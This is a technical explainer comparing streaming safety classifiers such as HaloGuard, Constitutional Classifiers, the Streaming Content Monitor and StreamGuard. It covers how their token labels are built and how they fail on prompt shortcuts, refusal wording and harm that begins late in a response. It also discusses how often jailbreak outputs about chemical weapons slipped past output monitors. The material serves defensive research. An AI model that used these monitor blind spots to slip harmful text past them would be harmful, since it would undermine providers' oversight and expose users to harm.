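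The twins also have to come from the same language model. In an early version of the corrective corpus, different models wrote the safe and the unsafe responses. Training on it raised matched-pair accuracy from 13.9% to 88%, but raised the average F1 on the six benchmarks by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of this discrepancy to writing style, because the classifier could learn which model had written a response and use that instead of judging the response. A high score on matched pairs can therefore come from another shortcut. In the final corpus, one model writes both twins, and an independent judge checks both labels.

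For unsafe responses with a late onset, the generator produces the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so the exact onset is known without a judge. But the style could change slightly where the pieces join, which is also where the harm begins. If the classifier learned to detect that change, it would do worse on ordinary responses, which have no join. The matched-pair test might not reveal this problem, since its responses came from the same pipeline.

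### Averaging two models, and what it costs

The researchers then trained a copy of the base model on the corrective corpus alone. The released classifier is the average of the two models. Each of its roughly 0.8 billion weights is halfway between the corresponding weights in the base model and the corrective model:

$$\theta_{\text{released}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{\text{corrective}}$$

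The corrective model started as a copy of the base model, so their corresponding weights still have similar functions and can be averaged. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense.

The corrective model wasn't good enough to release by itself. In an earlier round of this work, its average F1 on the six benchmarks was 69.1, compared with 72.8 for the base model. Training a new model on both corpora gave 70.7. The corrective model relied less on the prompt, but its scores fell in a narrower range, so no single threshold separated safe from unsafe responses as well as before. Averaging restored the range and kept most of the correction.

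The released model reaches an average F1 of 83.6 and wrongly flags 912 safe benchmark responses, down from 1,465. F1 improved most on XSTest-Response and WildGuardTest, where more than 80% of the responses are safe. The base model wrongly flagged 14.1% of the safe responses in each, while the released model flags 5.4% and 4.9%, respectively. This drop would be expected if the base model had been flagging safe answers to alarming prompts. However, the released model misses 30.1% of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest, slightly more than the base model's 28.7%.

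Averaging makes the classifier worse at catching late harm. Lenin and colleagues measured this with onset recall, which concerns harm that begins partway through a response. In an earlier round, the equal average had an onset recall of 47.6% and an F1 of 81.0, compared with 72.6% and 76.3 for the corrective model alone. Averaging thus raised F1 by about five points and lowered onset recall by 25 points. The exact size of this trade-off is uncertain, because the F1 of 76.3 doesn't match the 69.1 given elsewhere for the corrective model. Both figures come from earlier rounds, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

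F1 on ordinary benchmarks is a poor measure of how well a classifier catches late harm, although averaging is clearly worthwhile by that measure. Ant Group's Sing Team points out in the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) that most unsafe responses in existing safety datasets turn harmful near the start. A classifier that misses late harm loses few points on such data, so a developer who uses F1 to choose between models may discard the one that best catches late harm. Lenin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a provider who cares most about catching harm early may prefer a mixture with more of the corrective model. They also recommend delaying display by a few tokens when any exposure to harmful text would be unacceptable.

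### How strong is the evidence?

All these results come from the developer of the classifier, and the case for the diagnosis is stronger than the case for the cure.

The base model's failure on the matched pairs may be partly due to unfamiliar text, since the test responses came from the same pipeline as the corrective corpus, which the base model had never seen. But unfamiliar text doesn't readily explain why its mistakes on the two responses in a pair coincided so often, or why the first token's score already differed so much between the safe responses it flagged and those it passed.

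Lenin and colleagues don't give the released model's accuracy on the matched pairs. Besides the base model's 13.9%, they publish only the 88% from the corpus with mismatched generators, which they distrust. The improvement on safe-heavy benchmarks suggests that the released model depends less on the prompt, but doesn't show how much less. Even a matched-pair figure would favour HaloGuard, because the model was trained on data from the pipeline that produced the test.

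The benchmark results are also less independent than they look, because the researchers built the corrective corpus from the classifier's mistakes on the same six benchmarks used for the final score. They screened out copies and near-copies of all 12,347 benchmark responses, so the classifier did not simply memorise the answers. But it was still trained on new examples of the kinds of content it had got wrong on those benchmarks.

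HaloGuard's developers also chose the two stopping thresholds on these benchmarks. To check how much this had helped, they split each benchmark in half, chose the thresholds on one half and scored the other. The average F1 was 83.3, compared with 83.6 when they used the full benchmarks for both steps. This check doesn't remove the effect of the corrective corpus, which was shaped by errors that could come from either half. HaloGuard leads the best full-response versions of Qwen3Guard by 0.06 points, which is far too small a margin to support a ranking under these conditions. A benchmark that played no part in HaloGuard's development would allow a fairer comparison.

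The multilingual version's main training data covers 17 languages but has only one label per response. Outside English, every token of an unsafe response therefore counts as unsafe, including any harmless opening, which teaches the classifier to flag text before anything harmful has appeared. The classifier reached an F1 of 83.1 across the 17 languages, but F1 doesn't show whether it flags responses too early.

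### Do other classifiers take the same shortcut?

Ant Group's team separately reached a similar diagnosis in the *SingProbe Technical Report*, which warns that a classifier can look effective by reacting to an unsafe prompt or to early keywords. To test for this, the team built SingStreamBench, which has a manually verified version of 210 examples and a larger one of 2,428. Some examples pair a harmful prompt with a safe refusal. Others follow the safe opening of a response with more safe text, or put background information and harmless answers before the harm.

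The team measured each classifier's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful token a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four configurations of Qwen3Guard's streaming classifier scored about 0.95 on a conventional dataset from Li and colleagues, but between 0.83 and 0.85 on the larger version of SingStreamBench. Ant Group's own classifier, SingProbe, fell only from 0.95 to 0.93.

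Existing classifiers evidently perform worse on these examples, though they don't fail completely. The main results combine all example types, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from prompts and how much from late onsets or complicated questions. SingProbe may also have had an advantage because, as *Run One, Get Two* points out, the same language model marked the onsets in the benchmark and annotated SingProbe's training data. On the 813 unsafe responses used to test ToRA, the order was reversed, with Qwen3Guard's streaming classifier catching 84.7% and SingProbe 71.8% at a 5% false alarm rate.

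ToRA itself is a counterexample. Its developers recorded each response's highest score before the unsafe span and after its onset, and the medians were 0.002 and 0.984. A classifier that guessed from a harmful prompt would have given high scores from the start. The medians could hide a minority of responses that scored high early, but ToRA's scores typically stayed low until the harm appeared.

Full-response classifiers can also rely on the prompt. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on complete exchanges and then tested them with the response removed. Four reached an F1 of 0.53 to 0.54, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 with the response included. Flagging every exchange in that test set would give an F1 of only about 0.07, so these four had learned a good deal from the prompts. But with the response removed, more than half of the exchanges they flagged were safe.

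The fifth, Llama Guard 3, had an F1 of 0.13 without the response and 0.81 with it, the best result of the five. Mishra and colleagues suggest that it relies on the response because its developers built it to judge both prompts and responses. This can't be the whole explanation, since the same is true of WildGuard, one of the four that did fairly well from the prompt alone. The experiment measures what a classifier can infer from the prompt, but not how far the prompt overrides the response when both are present.

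Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, came closer to measuring that. They tested Llama Guard 3 on the same responses with and without their prompts. When a harmful prompt was included, the model wrongly classified 4% of safe responses as harmful, compared with 1% when the prompt was hidden. The researchers call this shortcut reasoning. The effect is small, and including the prompt also helped the model catch harmful responses. Among harmful responses to harmful prompts, the share where it classified the prompt as harmful but the response as safe fell from 26% to 16%. Some of that improvement may come from legitimate use of context.

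The same classifier misclassified over 99% of the exchanges in which a safe prompt led to a harmful response. Hiding safe prompts left its verdicts largely unchanged, so it was apparently failing to recognise the harm in the responses rather than relying too heavily on the prompts. Many responses in that benchmark concern Southeast Asian taboos and political sensitivities, which safety classifiers often lack knowledge of.

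A classifier can also read the response but rely on the wrong part of it. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested nine classifiers from six families and found that wording typical of a refusal makes them more likely to call a response safe. The paper attributes this to the use of responses from safety-trained models as training data. The effect appeared wherever the wording occurred in the response, and it was stronger when the wording expressed a more complete refusal. HaloGuard's corrective corpus addresses this weakness with responses that first refuse and then comply, labelled unsafe from the point where they comply.

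In model families with several sizes, the smaller classifiers were generally more susceptible to refusal wording. Size might also affect how much a classifier relies on the prompt shortcut. HaloGuard 2.0 is a small model, and Lenin and colleagues have not yet tested their method on a larger one.

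## Can labels from finished responses teach a classifier to judge unfinished ones?

People and models can label a response most reliably once it is complete. A developer can use that label to train a classifier on the response's prefixes, even though the classifier will see only a prefix in use. Two systems from 2025 do this. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn to predict the final verdict from every prefix. The Streaming Content Monitor, which Li and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, learns from labels on individual words and from a second scorer that reads the complete response.

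### One label for every prefix

A constitution, in Anthropic's sense, is a plain-language list of the content a model may and may not produce. Sharma and colleagues used such a list to have a model without safety training write prompts, followed by harmful and harmless responses. Each response has a single label $y$, which is 1 if the response as a whole is harmful and 0 if it is safe. The output classifier is a language model with an added linear layer that produces a probability of harm at every token. Training minimises

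$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here $t_{1:T}$ is the complete response and $t_{1:T'}$ is the prefix containing its first $T'$ tokens. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the usual penalty for failing to predict the next token, and it helps prevent overfitting. The second is the binary cross-entropy, which is $-\ln p$ for a harmful response and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a safe one. The sum includes it once for each prefix, always with the same label $y$. In the 200-token response about the mystery novel, the spoiler begins at token 121, so the 120 tokens about the hotel also get the label "harmful".

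Labelling a harmless description as harmful looks like a mistake, but over many responses it teaches the classifier to forecast. Suppose the training data contain 100 responses with this opening, and ten of them go on to name the murderer. The classifier has to give all 100 the same score $p$ at token 50, so its average penalty there is

$$-0.1 \ln p - 0.9 \ln(1-p).$$

The expected loss is lowest at $p = 0.1$, which is the prefix risk. Each finished response serves as one sample of how the prefix might end. Long prefixes rarely occur twice in real data, so the classifier has to generalise from similar ones. Some developers instead sample several endings for the same prefix to get a less noisy label.

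The risk in the training data may differ from the risk in use. If the data contain one harmful and one safe response with this opening, the best score is 50%, even if the deployed model would produce the harmful ending only one time in ten. Sharma and colleagues point out this problem in a later paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). A provider therefore can't treat the score as a probability and has to set the threshold by testing it on realistic conversations. For the 2025 system, the researchers picked the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within fixed limits. One limit was that the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the false positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection.

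During training, the prediction at each token gradually shifts from that token's own score to the highest score so far. A weight $\omega$, which rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training, controls the shift:

$$p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'}) = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_{T'}) + \omega \max_{\tau \le T'} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

Here $z_\tau$ is the linear layer's output at token $\tau$, and $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. Using the maximum from the start could make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token receives a correction.

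Using the maximum increases the penalty for early false alarms. If a safe 200-token response scores 0.8 at token 20, that score counts as an error at all 181 tokens from there to the end. Using the maximum also lowers the best score to give the mystery opening from 10% to about 6%, assuming the classifier judges the later tokens correctly. In the 90 safe responses, the opening's score carries over to the last 80 tokens, so a high score on the opening is penalized more.

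This output classifier receives only the response, so it can't judge by the prompt, but it could still judge by the subject of the response. Harmless training examples on related subjects counteract this, and adding them improved robustness (the share of attacks caught at a fixed false positive rate) by more than 40%. The researchers kept the linear layer because it makes streaming simpler, although a classifier that gave its verdict as a predicted word did better.

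### Does the classifier stop responses in time?

Most of Anthropic's automated tests ran the classifiers on complete responses, so they couldn't show how much a user would have read before a classifier stopped the response. Sharma and colleagues checked this separately. They turned ten questions about chemical weapons into jailbreak attempts by combining published techniques, techniques from Anthropic's internal testing and automatic changes to the text. They kept the attempts that worked on a model without safety training.

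The test used about 10,000 complete responses to jailbreaking attempts. The prompt and output classifiers together blocked 96.70% of them. When only the output classifier caught an attempt, the researchers cut the response at the first token that scored above the threshold, leaving the text a user would have seen. A language model compared this text with an answer to the same question from a model without safety training and judged it harmful in 117 cases, so the system stopped 1.17% of all jailbreaking attempts too late.

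That is a low rate, but the denominator includes every attempt that the prompt classifier blocked before the user saw anything. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many attempts it blocked in this test. If it blocked 9,000, the output classifier alone would have stopped 670, about 17% of them too late. If it blocked 5,000, the share stopped too late would have been 2.5%.

The figure also leaves out the 3.30% of attempts that neither classifier blocked. Some of those responses were probably refusals or useless answers, but if all of them had been harmful, the system would have let harmful text through in 4.47% of attempts.

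Two choices in the method could make the result look better than it is. The researchers had tuned the thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible in their jailbreak dataset, which is apparently where the 10,000 responses came from. The judge also compared each fragment with a full answer, so one useful step from a long procedure might not have counted as harmful. Still, this check is stricter than those in many evaluations. In their later paper, for example, Sharma and colleagues count a flag anywhere in the response as a successful defence, and acknowledge that this may understate the attack success rate.

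The test also doesn't isolate late harm. An answer to a question about chemical weapons can be harmful from its first sentence, and the researchers don't break the results down by where the harm begins. A classifier that stopped every response at the first chemical term would let almost no harmful text through on this test.

The false positive rates give some indirect evidence of whether Anthropic's classifiers do this. On 5,000 ordinary conversations from Anthropic's chat service, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, which has much harder questions. So the classifiers don't treat all chemistry as harmful, but they often mistake advanced chemistry for harmful chemistry. Sharma and colleagues think larger classifiers would make this mistake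 less often, since the false positive rate generally fell as classifier size increased.

### Labels for individual words

Li and colleagues wanted labels that show where in a response the harm is. Their dataset, FineHarm, contains 29,082 prompt–response pairs. They labelled it in three steps:

1. A language model split each response into sentences and marked each sentence as harmful or safe.
2. The researchers kept a harmful response only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a safe response only if it had none.
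3. In each harmful sentence, they labelled the content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) as harmful and the function words, such as prepositions, as safe.

In the harmful responses to harmful prompts, 46% of the sentences and about 33% of the words ended up with the harmful label.

These labels also depend on hindsight, because the labelling model had access to the whole response when it judged each sentence. Its instructions were broad and required it to mark even sentences that were merely sensitive.

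Li and colleagues also tried two other ways to find harmful words. One compared the probabilities that a safety-trained model and an uncensored model gave to each token, and the other asked a language model to make the response harmless by deleting words. They inspected the results and judged both methods unreliable. They also trained a classifier on each kind of label and compared macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and safe responses. The classifier trained on content-word labels scored 97.9, compared with 92.8 for deletion and 89.9 for the probability comparison. But these scores measure verdicts on whole responses, so they don't show whether the labels are in the right places. Ant Group's team inspected FineHarm by hand for the *SingProbe Technical Report* and found substantial noise in the word labels.

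The short spoiler from the reading app shows how the schemes differ: "The story opens in a seaside hotel. Everyone suspects the doctor, but the gardener did it." The table also includes the onset labels Lenin and colleagues used for HaloGuard.

| Part of the response | Whole-response label | FineHarm-style labels | Onset labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story opens in a seaside hotel. | all harmful | all safe | all safe |
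| Everyone suspects the doctor, but | all harmful | "suspects" and "doctor" harmful | all safe |
| the gardener did it. | all harmful | "gardener" and "did" harmful | all harmful |

FineHarm's method would label "suspects" and "doctor" as harmful because they are in the same sentence as the spoiler, although they reveal nothing themselves. A classifier that reproduced these labels and stopped at the first harmful word would stop before the spoiler, but only because the labels reflect how the sentence ends. If it stopped at the fourth harmful word, it would stop after "did", when the reader already knows who the murderer is.

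No classifier could reproduce these labels perfectly on both responses in a matched pair. The safe version, in which "the gardener finds a second letter", has the same first 14 words and is labelled safe throughout. The whole-response labels therefore conflict at all 14 shared words, the FineHarm-style labels at three ("suspects", "doctor" and "gardener"), and the onset labels at two ("the" and "gardener"). If both versions are equally common in the training data, a classifier can match the label at each of those words at most 50% of the time. Finer labels reduce the conflict but can't remove it as long as a word's label depends on what comes after it.

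### A scorer that exists only during training

The Streaming Content Monitor is built on a Qwen2.5 language model with 0.5, 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. During training it has two scorers. The token scorer computes a probability of harm, $c_i$, for each token from that token's hidden state. The holistic scorer computes a single probability, $c_{\text{hol}}$, from only the last token's hidden state, which can draw on the whole response.

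Both scorers use the same underlying model, so training the holistic scorer also changes the hidden states that the token scorer uses. Li and colleagues intend this to give the token scorer rough information about what may come next. After training, they remove the holistic scorer, and the token scorer uses only the prompt and the prefix.

The training loss has three parts:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{tok}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{hol}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}}$$

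The first two are cross-entropy penalties for wrong token labels and a wrong response label, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. The third, the consistency loss, links the two scorers:

$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log\big(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\text{tok}}\big), \qquad c_{\text{tok}} = \max_i c_i$$

It expresses the rule that a harmful response must contain at least one harmful token. The table shows what it penalises, using natural logarithms.

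| Case | $c_{\text{hol}}$ | Highest token score | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful response, no token flagged | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.66 |
| Harmful response, one token flagged | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Safe response, no token flagged | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Safe response, one token wrongly flagged | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.003 |

In the first row, the loss is $-\ln(1 - 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.10) = -\ln 0.19 \approx 1.66$. Raising a single token's score to 0.95 almost eliminates it.

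The consistency loss doesn't depend on which token is flagged, because it uses the maximum over all tokens regardless of position. In the 200-token mystery response, the loss is 0.05 whether the flagged token is the first, the 121st or the last. The loss therefore rewards flagging one token anywhere in the response, with no added reward for flagging it early. Only the word labels can train the classifier to flag harm at the right time.

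Anthropic's objective, by contrast, penalizes late detection heavily. Suppose a classifier gives the first 120 tokens of the same response a score of 0.1 and the last 80 a score of 0.98. The cross-entropy totals about 276 over the opening and less than 2 over the rest. Training therefore pushes the classifier strongly to raise its score earlier, even where the text gives no grounds for doing so. Only safe responses with similar openings counteract that pressure.

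Li and colleagues also say that every token in a safe response should be judged safe, but the last row of the table shows that the formula doesn't enforce this. A false flag in a safe response even lowers the consistency loss slightly. This is consistent with their experiments, where they report frequent false alarms when $\alpha = 0$. In that setting, the word labels aren't used and the token scorer learns only through the consistency loss.

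When the Monitors were trained with word labels, adding the consistency loss helped all three sizes catch more harmful responses. In the largest Monitor, recall rose from 92.4% to 97.2%, while precision fell from 99.0% to 97.1%. The smallest Monitor also gained recall and lost precision, and the middle one improved on both.

### What the Monitor's results measure

Li and colleagues compared the Monitor with ordinary classifiers trained on complete responses. They tested these classifiers both on the complete response and on every prefix in turn. The scores are macro F1.

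| Size of Qwen2.5 model | Ordinary classifier, complete response | Ordinary classifier, every prefix | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The ordinary classifiers do much worse on prefixes because they learned only from complete text. The Monitor roughly matches their complete-response scores at the two smaller sizes and beats them at the largest. But the ordinary 7-billion-parameter classifier does worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, so its training may have gone badly.

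All the systems used the delay-$k$ rule, which stops a response after $k$ flagged tokens. The researchers tried $k$ from 1 to 10 and thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, and kept the best combination for each system. This was $k = 4$ with a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 for the Monitor, and $k = 10$ with a threshold of 0.9 for the two larger ordinary classifiers. The latter was the strictest setting tested, and an even stricter one might have reduced those classifiers' false alarms and narrowed the gap.

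The paper's main result is a macro F1 above 0.95 after seeing the first 18% of a response on average, but that average covers only harmful responses. The Monitor has to read a safe response to the end before passing it, so it doesn't reach that F1 from 18% of the text. The Monitor stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens, and over 80% within the first 30%.

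The typical stop, after 18% of the response, could also come after the harm has begun. Harmful responses to harmful prompts average about 21 sentences, so 18% is nearly four sentences. If harmful sentences made up 46% of the total and were scattered at random, the first would on average be about the second sentence.

Li and colleagues found that harmful words are spread roughly evenly through the responses, and argue that the Monitor therefore can't succeed by memorising where harm occurs. That is reasonable, but an even spread would also result if most responses were harmful from start to finish. FineHarm does contain some late harm. In one published example, the response sorts numbers and writes a poem before answering a harmful question. The researchers also describe a response that condemns a crime and then turns to instructions with the word "However", which the Monitor used as a cue.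 But safe answers use "However" too, and the paper doesn't report separate results for harm that starts late.

### How far would the prompt alone get?

A classifier could also use the prompt shortcut on FineHarm. Of its 29,082 pairs, 12,677 combine a harmful prompt with a harmful response, and 10,154 combine a harmless prompt with a safe response. Copying the prompt's label without reading the response would give the correct response label for 22,831 pairs, or 78.5%.

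The weakest ordinary classifier performs almost exactly like this guess:

| | Guess from the prompt | 7-billion classifier, every prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on harmful responses | 67.5% | 67.9% |
| Recall on harmful responses | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Recall on safe responses | 62.5% | 63.2% |
| Macro F1 | 78.3 | 78.6 |

The first column comes from the whole dataset, and the second comes from a test set containing about a tenth of it. The match doesn't prove that the classifier used the prompt. Li and colleagues describe its input as the response, so it may have reacted to subjects that refusals and harmful answers share. Either way, the Monitor's largest improvement, almost 19 points, is over a classifier that did no better than copying the prompt's label.

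The Monitor scores far above 78.5%, so it must use the response. To beat 78.5%, it mainly has to recognise the 6,091 safe responses to harmful prompts. These average 163 words, compared with 416 for the harmful responses, and many are probably refusals that are obvious from the first sentence. Writing style may also help, because all the safe responses came from an existing dataset, while an uncensored model wrote about 40% of the harmful ones in the initial collection. This could be the same shortcut that Lenin and colleagues suspected in their early corrective data.

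The most informative cases are the 160 harmful responses to harmless prompts, where judging by either the prompt or a refusal-based rule gives the wrong label. The test set should contain only about 16 of them.

Li and colleagues didn't run a prompt-only control, which would show how much the response adds. Mishra and colleagues did, and they also tested their classifiers on 10%, 20% and so on of the response. With 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their final AUPRC (area under the precision–recall curve), which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Mishra and colleagues add that classifiers trained for early decisions might do better. Most of the evidence in their corpus evidently comes early, so we can learn little about late harm from the average.

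### Which labels help when harm comes late?

*Kelp* (2025) describes a streaming classifier that scores very well on FineHarm without needing word labels. Trained and tested on that dataset, it reached a macro F1 of 97.57, compared with 97.45 for the largest Monitor. It stopped at the first flagged token, while the Monitor needed four.

The *SingProbe Technical Report* contains a more direct comparison. Ant Group's team trained two versions of a classifier on the same data, with the same architecture and underlying language model. One version gave every token the label of the whole response and equal weight, much like the first stage of Anthropic's training. The other also used whole-response labels, but gave more weight to tokens the classifier already scored as risky.

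In a harmful response, this weighting reduces the influence of a safe-looking opening. Suppose the first 120 tokens score 0.1 and the last 80 score 0.9. With equal weights, the opening gets 60% of the total weight. Once the scores are spread out enough, the team's weights are proportional to $e^{p/\tau}$, where $p$ is the token's score and $\tau$ is a temperature. If $\tau$ were 0.2, the opening's share would fall below 3%. In the safe twin, where every token scores 0.1, it would stay at 60%. The best score for an opening that appears once in each twin would then be about 0.04, compared with 0.5 under equal weights.

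The team measured how well each version separated harmful tokens from safe ones, using the AUC.

| Test set | Equal weights | More weight on risky tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FineHarm | 0.947 | 0.955 |
| SingStreamBench, verified version | 0.918 | 0.960 |
| SingStreamBench, larger version | 0.904 | 0.929 |

The difference is less than 1 point on FineHarm, but about 4 and 2.5 points on the two versions of SingStreamBench, which includes safe openings by design. Both classifiers had the same training data, so any similarity between that data and the benchmark should help them about equally. Equal weighting appears to lower scores only slightly when harm comes early and more when it comes late.

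The weighting also makes the classifier mostly detect harm that has already appeared, whereas a classifier trained with equal weights learns to forecast the ending. The AUC in this comparison counts every token before the onset as safe, so it penalises a classifier for giving a risky opening a high score, even when that score is a correct forecast. Testing the forecast would require knowing how often each opening leads to harm, but a single finished response provides only a label of 0 or 1.

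## Can a classifier learn to forecast harm from sampled continuations?

A developer can estimate how risky an opening is by having language models finish it many times, with each sampled ending called a rollout. Suppose the mystery app has written 120 tokens about the hotel and its guests, and 2 of 16 rollouts name the murderer. The estimated prefix risk is then 12.5%.

Two streaming classifiers learned from rollouts. Qwen3Guard's developers used rollouts to find where a response becomes unsafe, then trained the streaming version on labels marking that point. *Predict, Don't React*, a paper from the company SB Intuitions, presents StreamGuard, which learned to predict the average outcome of the rollouts. All the sampling happens before training. In use, both classifiers score the prefix without generating text, unlike systems that write out a predicted continuation before judging it. The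 largest StreamGuard model takes 9.5 milliseconds per token, slightly less than the 9.8 milliseconds an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model takes to generate one.

### Finding the first unsafe token

The method in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* starts with a response that already has the label "unsafe" or "controversial". The Qwen Team uses "controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the provider's policy. The procedure then looks for the token where the problem begins:

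1. Several language models continue the response from each prefix.
2. The full-response version of Qwen3Guard judges every completed text. A prefix passes this test if at least 85% of its completions are unsafe or controversial.
3. A much larger language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, reads the prefix alone. Its instructions are to judge the text as it stands, without predicting what comes next.
4. The first token whose prefix fails to satisfy this judge and also passes the 85% test becomes the boundary. That token and all later ones get the response's label, and all earlier tokens count as safe.

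The team chose 85% because it agreed well with human annotations in pilot experiments.

Without the second judge, the boundary would often come too early, because rollouts can exaggerate the risk. Language models may continue a sensitive conversation harmfully whatever the last token was, so a harmless token can have mostly harmful continuations. Random variation adds to the problem, because the procedure tests many prefixes and keeps the first that qualifies. Suppose the true share of harmful endings is 70% throughout a stretch of 20 tokens, and the procedure samples 16 rollouts per token. At least 14 must be harmful to reach 85%. This happens by chance about 10% of the time at each token, but almost 90% of the time at least once in the stretch.

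If the judge flags a single alarming word but most of the sampled continuations are harmless, that word isn't marked as the boundary.

### Training on the average outcome

StreamGuard's developers took prompts and responses from the training portions of four public datasets. For each prefix they wanted to label, Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion each wrote four continuations. The full-response version of Qwen3Guard then judged the 16 completed responses in its strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe. The training target is the average of the 16 scores:

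$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{m=1}^{16} J\big(x,\; y_{\le t},\; \tilde{y}^{(m)}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\le t}$ is the prefix, $\tilde{y}^{(m)}$ is the $m$-th rollout, and $J$ is the judge's score from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). If StreamGuard predicts a risk of $p_t$, its cross-entropy loss at that token is

$$-\hat{v}_t \ln p_t - (1-\hat{v}_t)\ln(1-p_t).$$

At the last token of a response there is nothing left to sample, so the target is the response's own label. In use, StreamGuard stops a response after two consecutive scores above 0.5.

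Computing the targets by sampling 16 continuations at every token of a 200-token response takes 3,200 rollouts. For the datasets with longer responses, the researchers labelled the opening densely and the rest more sparsely. They also tested much sparser schedules, and a version with targets at only about every eighth token did practically as well, which would reduce the 3,200 rollouts to about 400.

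The targets can't be more accurate than the judge. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe endings and misses 15% of harmful ones. An opening with a true risk of 10% then gets an average target of

$$0.1 \times 0.85 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.13.$$

More rollouts would bring the target closer to 0.13, but not to 0.10. If the judge consistently misses some kind of implicit harm, all 16 scores are wrong in the same direction, and StreamGuard learns to treat such responses as safe.

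### The spoiler under both methods

The earlier spoiler was "The story opens in a seaside hotel. Everyone suspects the doctor, but the gardener did it." The table shows what the two methods might produce for it if each word were one token. The rollout counts are invented.

| Last word of the prefix | Harmful rollouts | Is the prefix itself a spoiler? | Qwen3Guard label | StreamGuard target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
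| hotel | 1 of 16 | no | safe | 0.06 |
| but | 5 of 16 | no | safe | 0.31 |
| the | 6 of 16 | no | safe | 0.38 |
| gardener | 10 of 16 | no | safe | 0.63 |
| did | 16 of 16 | yes | unsafe | 1.00 |
| it | none needed | yes | unsafe | 1.00 |

If each classifier reproduced its column perfectly and needed two consecutive flags to stop the response, StreamGuard would stop it at "did" and Qwen3Guard at "it". StreamGuard's forecast would stop the response one word earlier, but still after the reader knows who the murderer is.

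The safe version continues with "the gardener finds a second letter". If only one rollout in 16 is harmful after "finds", the StreamGuard target falls from 0.63 to 0.06, and the response continues. The two versions share 14 words. Qwen3Guard's labels mark those words as safe in both versions, and StreamGuard's targets for them differ only by sampling error, but whole-response labels contradict each other at all 14 words.

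The methods differ more when the response announces what is coming. Suppose the model writes "Now I'll tell you who the murderer is:" and 15 of 16 rollouts then name the gardener. The prefix doesn't contain the name yet, so a judge that reads only the prefix rates it safe, and the Qwen3Guard label is also safe. StreamGuard's target is 15/16, or about 0.94, and a classifier that has learned to predict this target can stop the response before the name appears.

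Forecasting could also help with distributed harm. After the third of five clues, most rollouts may include the remaining two, so the target rises even though the reader can't yet identify the murderer. This only works if the judge flags the five clues together as giving away the ending.

For the long response with a prefix risk of 10% at token 120, neither method gives a warning. Rollouts measure the uncertainty about the ending but don't reduce it, so StreamGuard's average target there is 0.10, far below its threshold of 0.5.

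### Are rollouts better than the final label?

*Predict, Don't React* argues that whole-response labels, which Anthropic used for its 2025 classifier, wrongly mark generic openings such as "I", "The" or "This" as unsafe whenever the response later turns harmful.

That is true of the individual labels, but the classifier does best by predicting their average, as with the mystery opening. If 300 of 1,000 responses to the same question that begin with "The" contain a spoiler, the best score for "The" is 0.3. If the model that wrote the responses also generates the rollouts, about 30% of the rollouts contain one too, so the best score is again 0.3.

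For any prefix, the target enters the loss only as a multiplier of $\ln p$ and $\ln(1-p)$, so the best prediction depends only on the target's average. If $r$ is the probability that a continuation is harmful, a single final label and the mean of 16 rollouts both average to $r$. The best prediction is therefore the same for both training targets if the prompts, judge and source of continuations are the same.

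One real difference is the noise in the target. A single label has variance $r(1-r)$, while the mean of 16 independent rollouts has variance

$$\frac{r(1-r)}{16}.$$

At a risk of 10%, the standard deviation of the training target falls from 0.30 with the final label to 0.075 with rollouts. The final label also repeats the same error at every token. When a response turns out harmful after a 120-token opening with a 10% risk, all 120 tokens get the target 1, whereas rollouts give each prefix a separate estimate near 0.10.

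The noise in final labels averages out with enough data, but it could hurt a classifier trained on little. The classifier also reads the prompt, and a particular prompt may appear with only one response in the training set. If that response is harmful, a large classifier could memorise that this prompt followed by "The" means harm. A target of 0.3 from sampled continuations would teach it a less extreme prediction. The claim about generic openings is therefore plausible for small or repetitive datasets, but it isn't a general flaw of final labels.

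Generic openings can still get high targets from rollouts. If the prompt is "Who did it?" and almost every rollout names the murderer, the opening word "The" gets a target close to 1. This forecast is correct, but it depends entirely on the prompt, so it adds little to a prompt filter.

The other difference is that final labels reflect the endings in the dataset, which may contain far more harmful responses than users would receive, whereas rollouts reflect the models a developer chooses to sample from. Those models can be similar to the one in use, but a poor choice will make the targets misleading.

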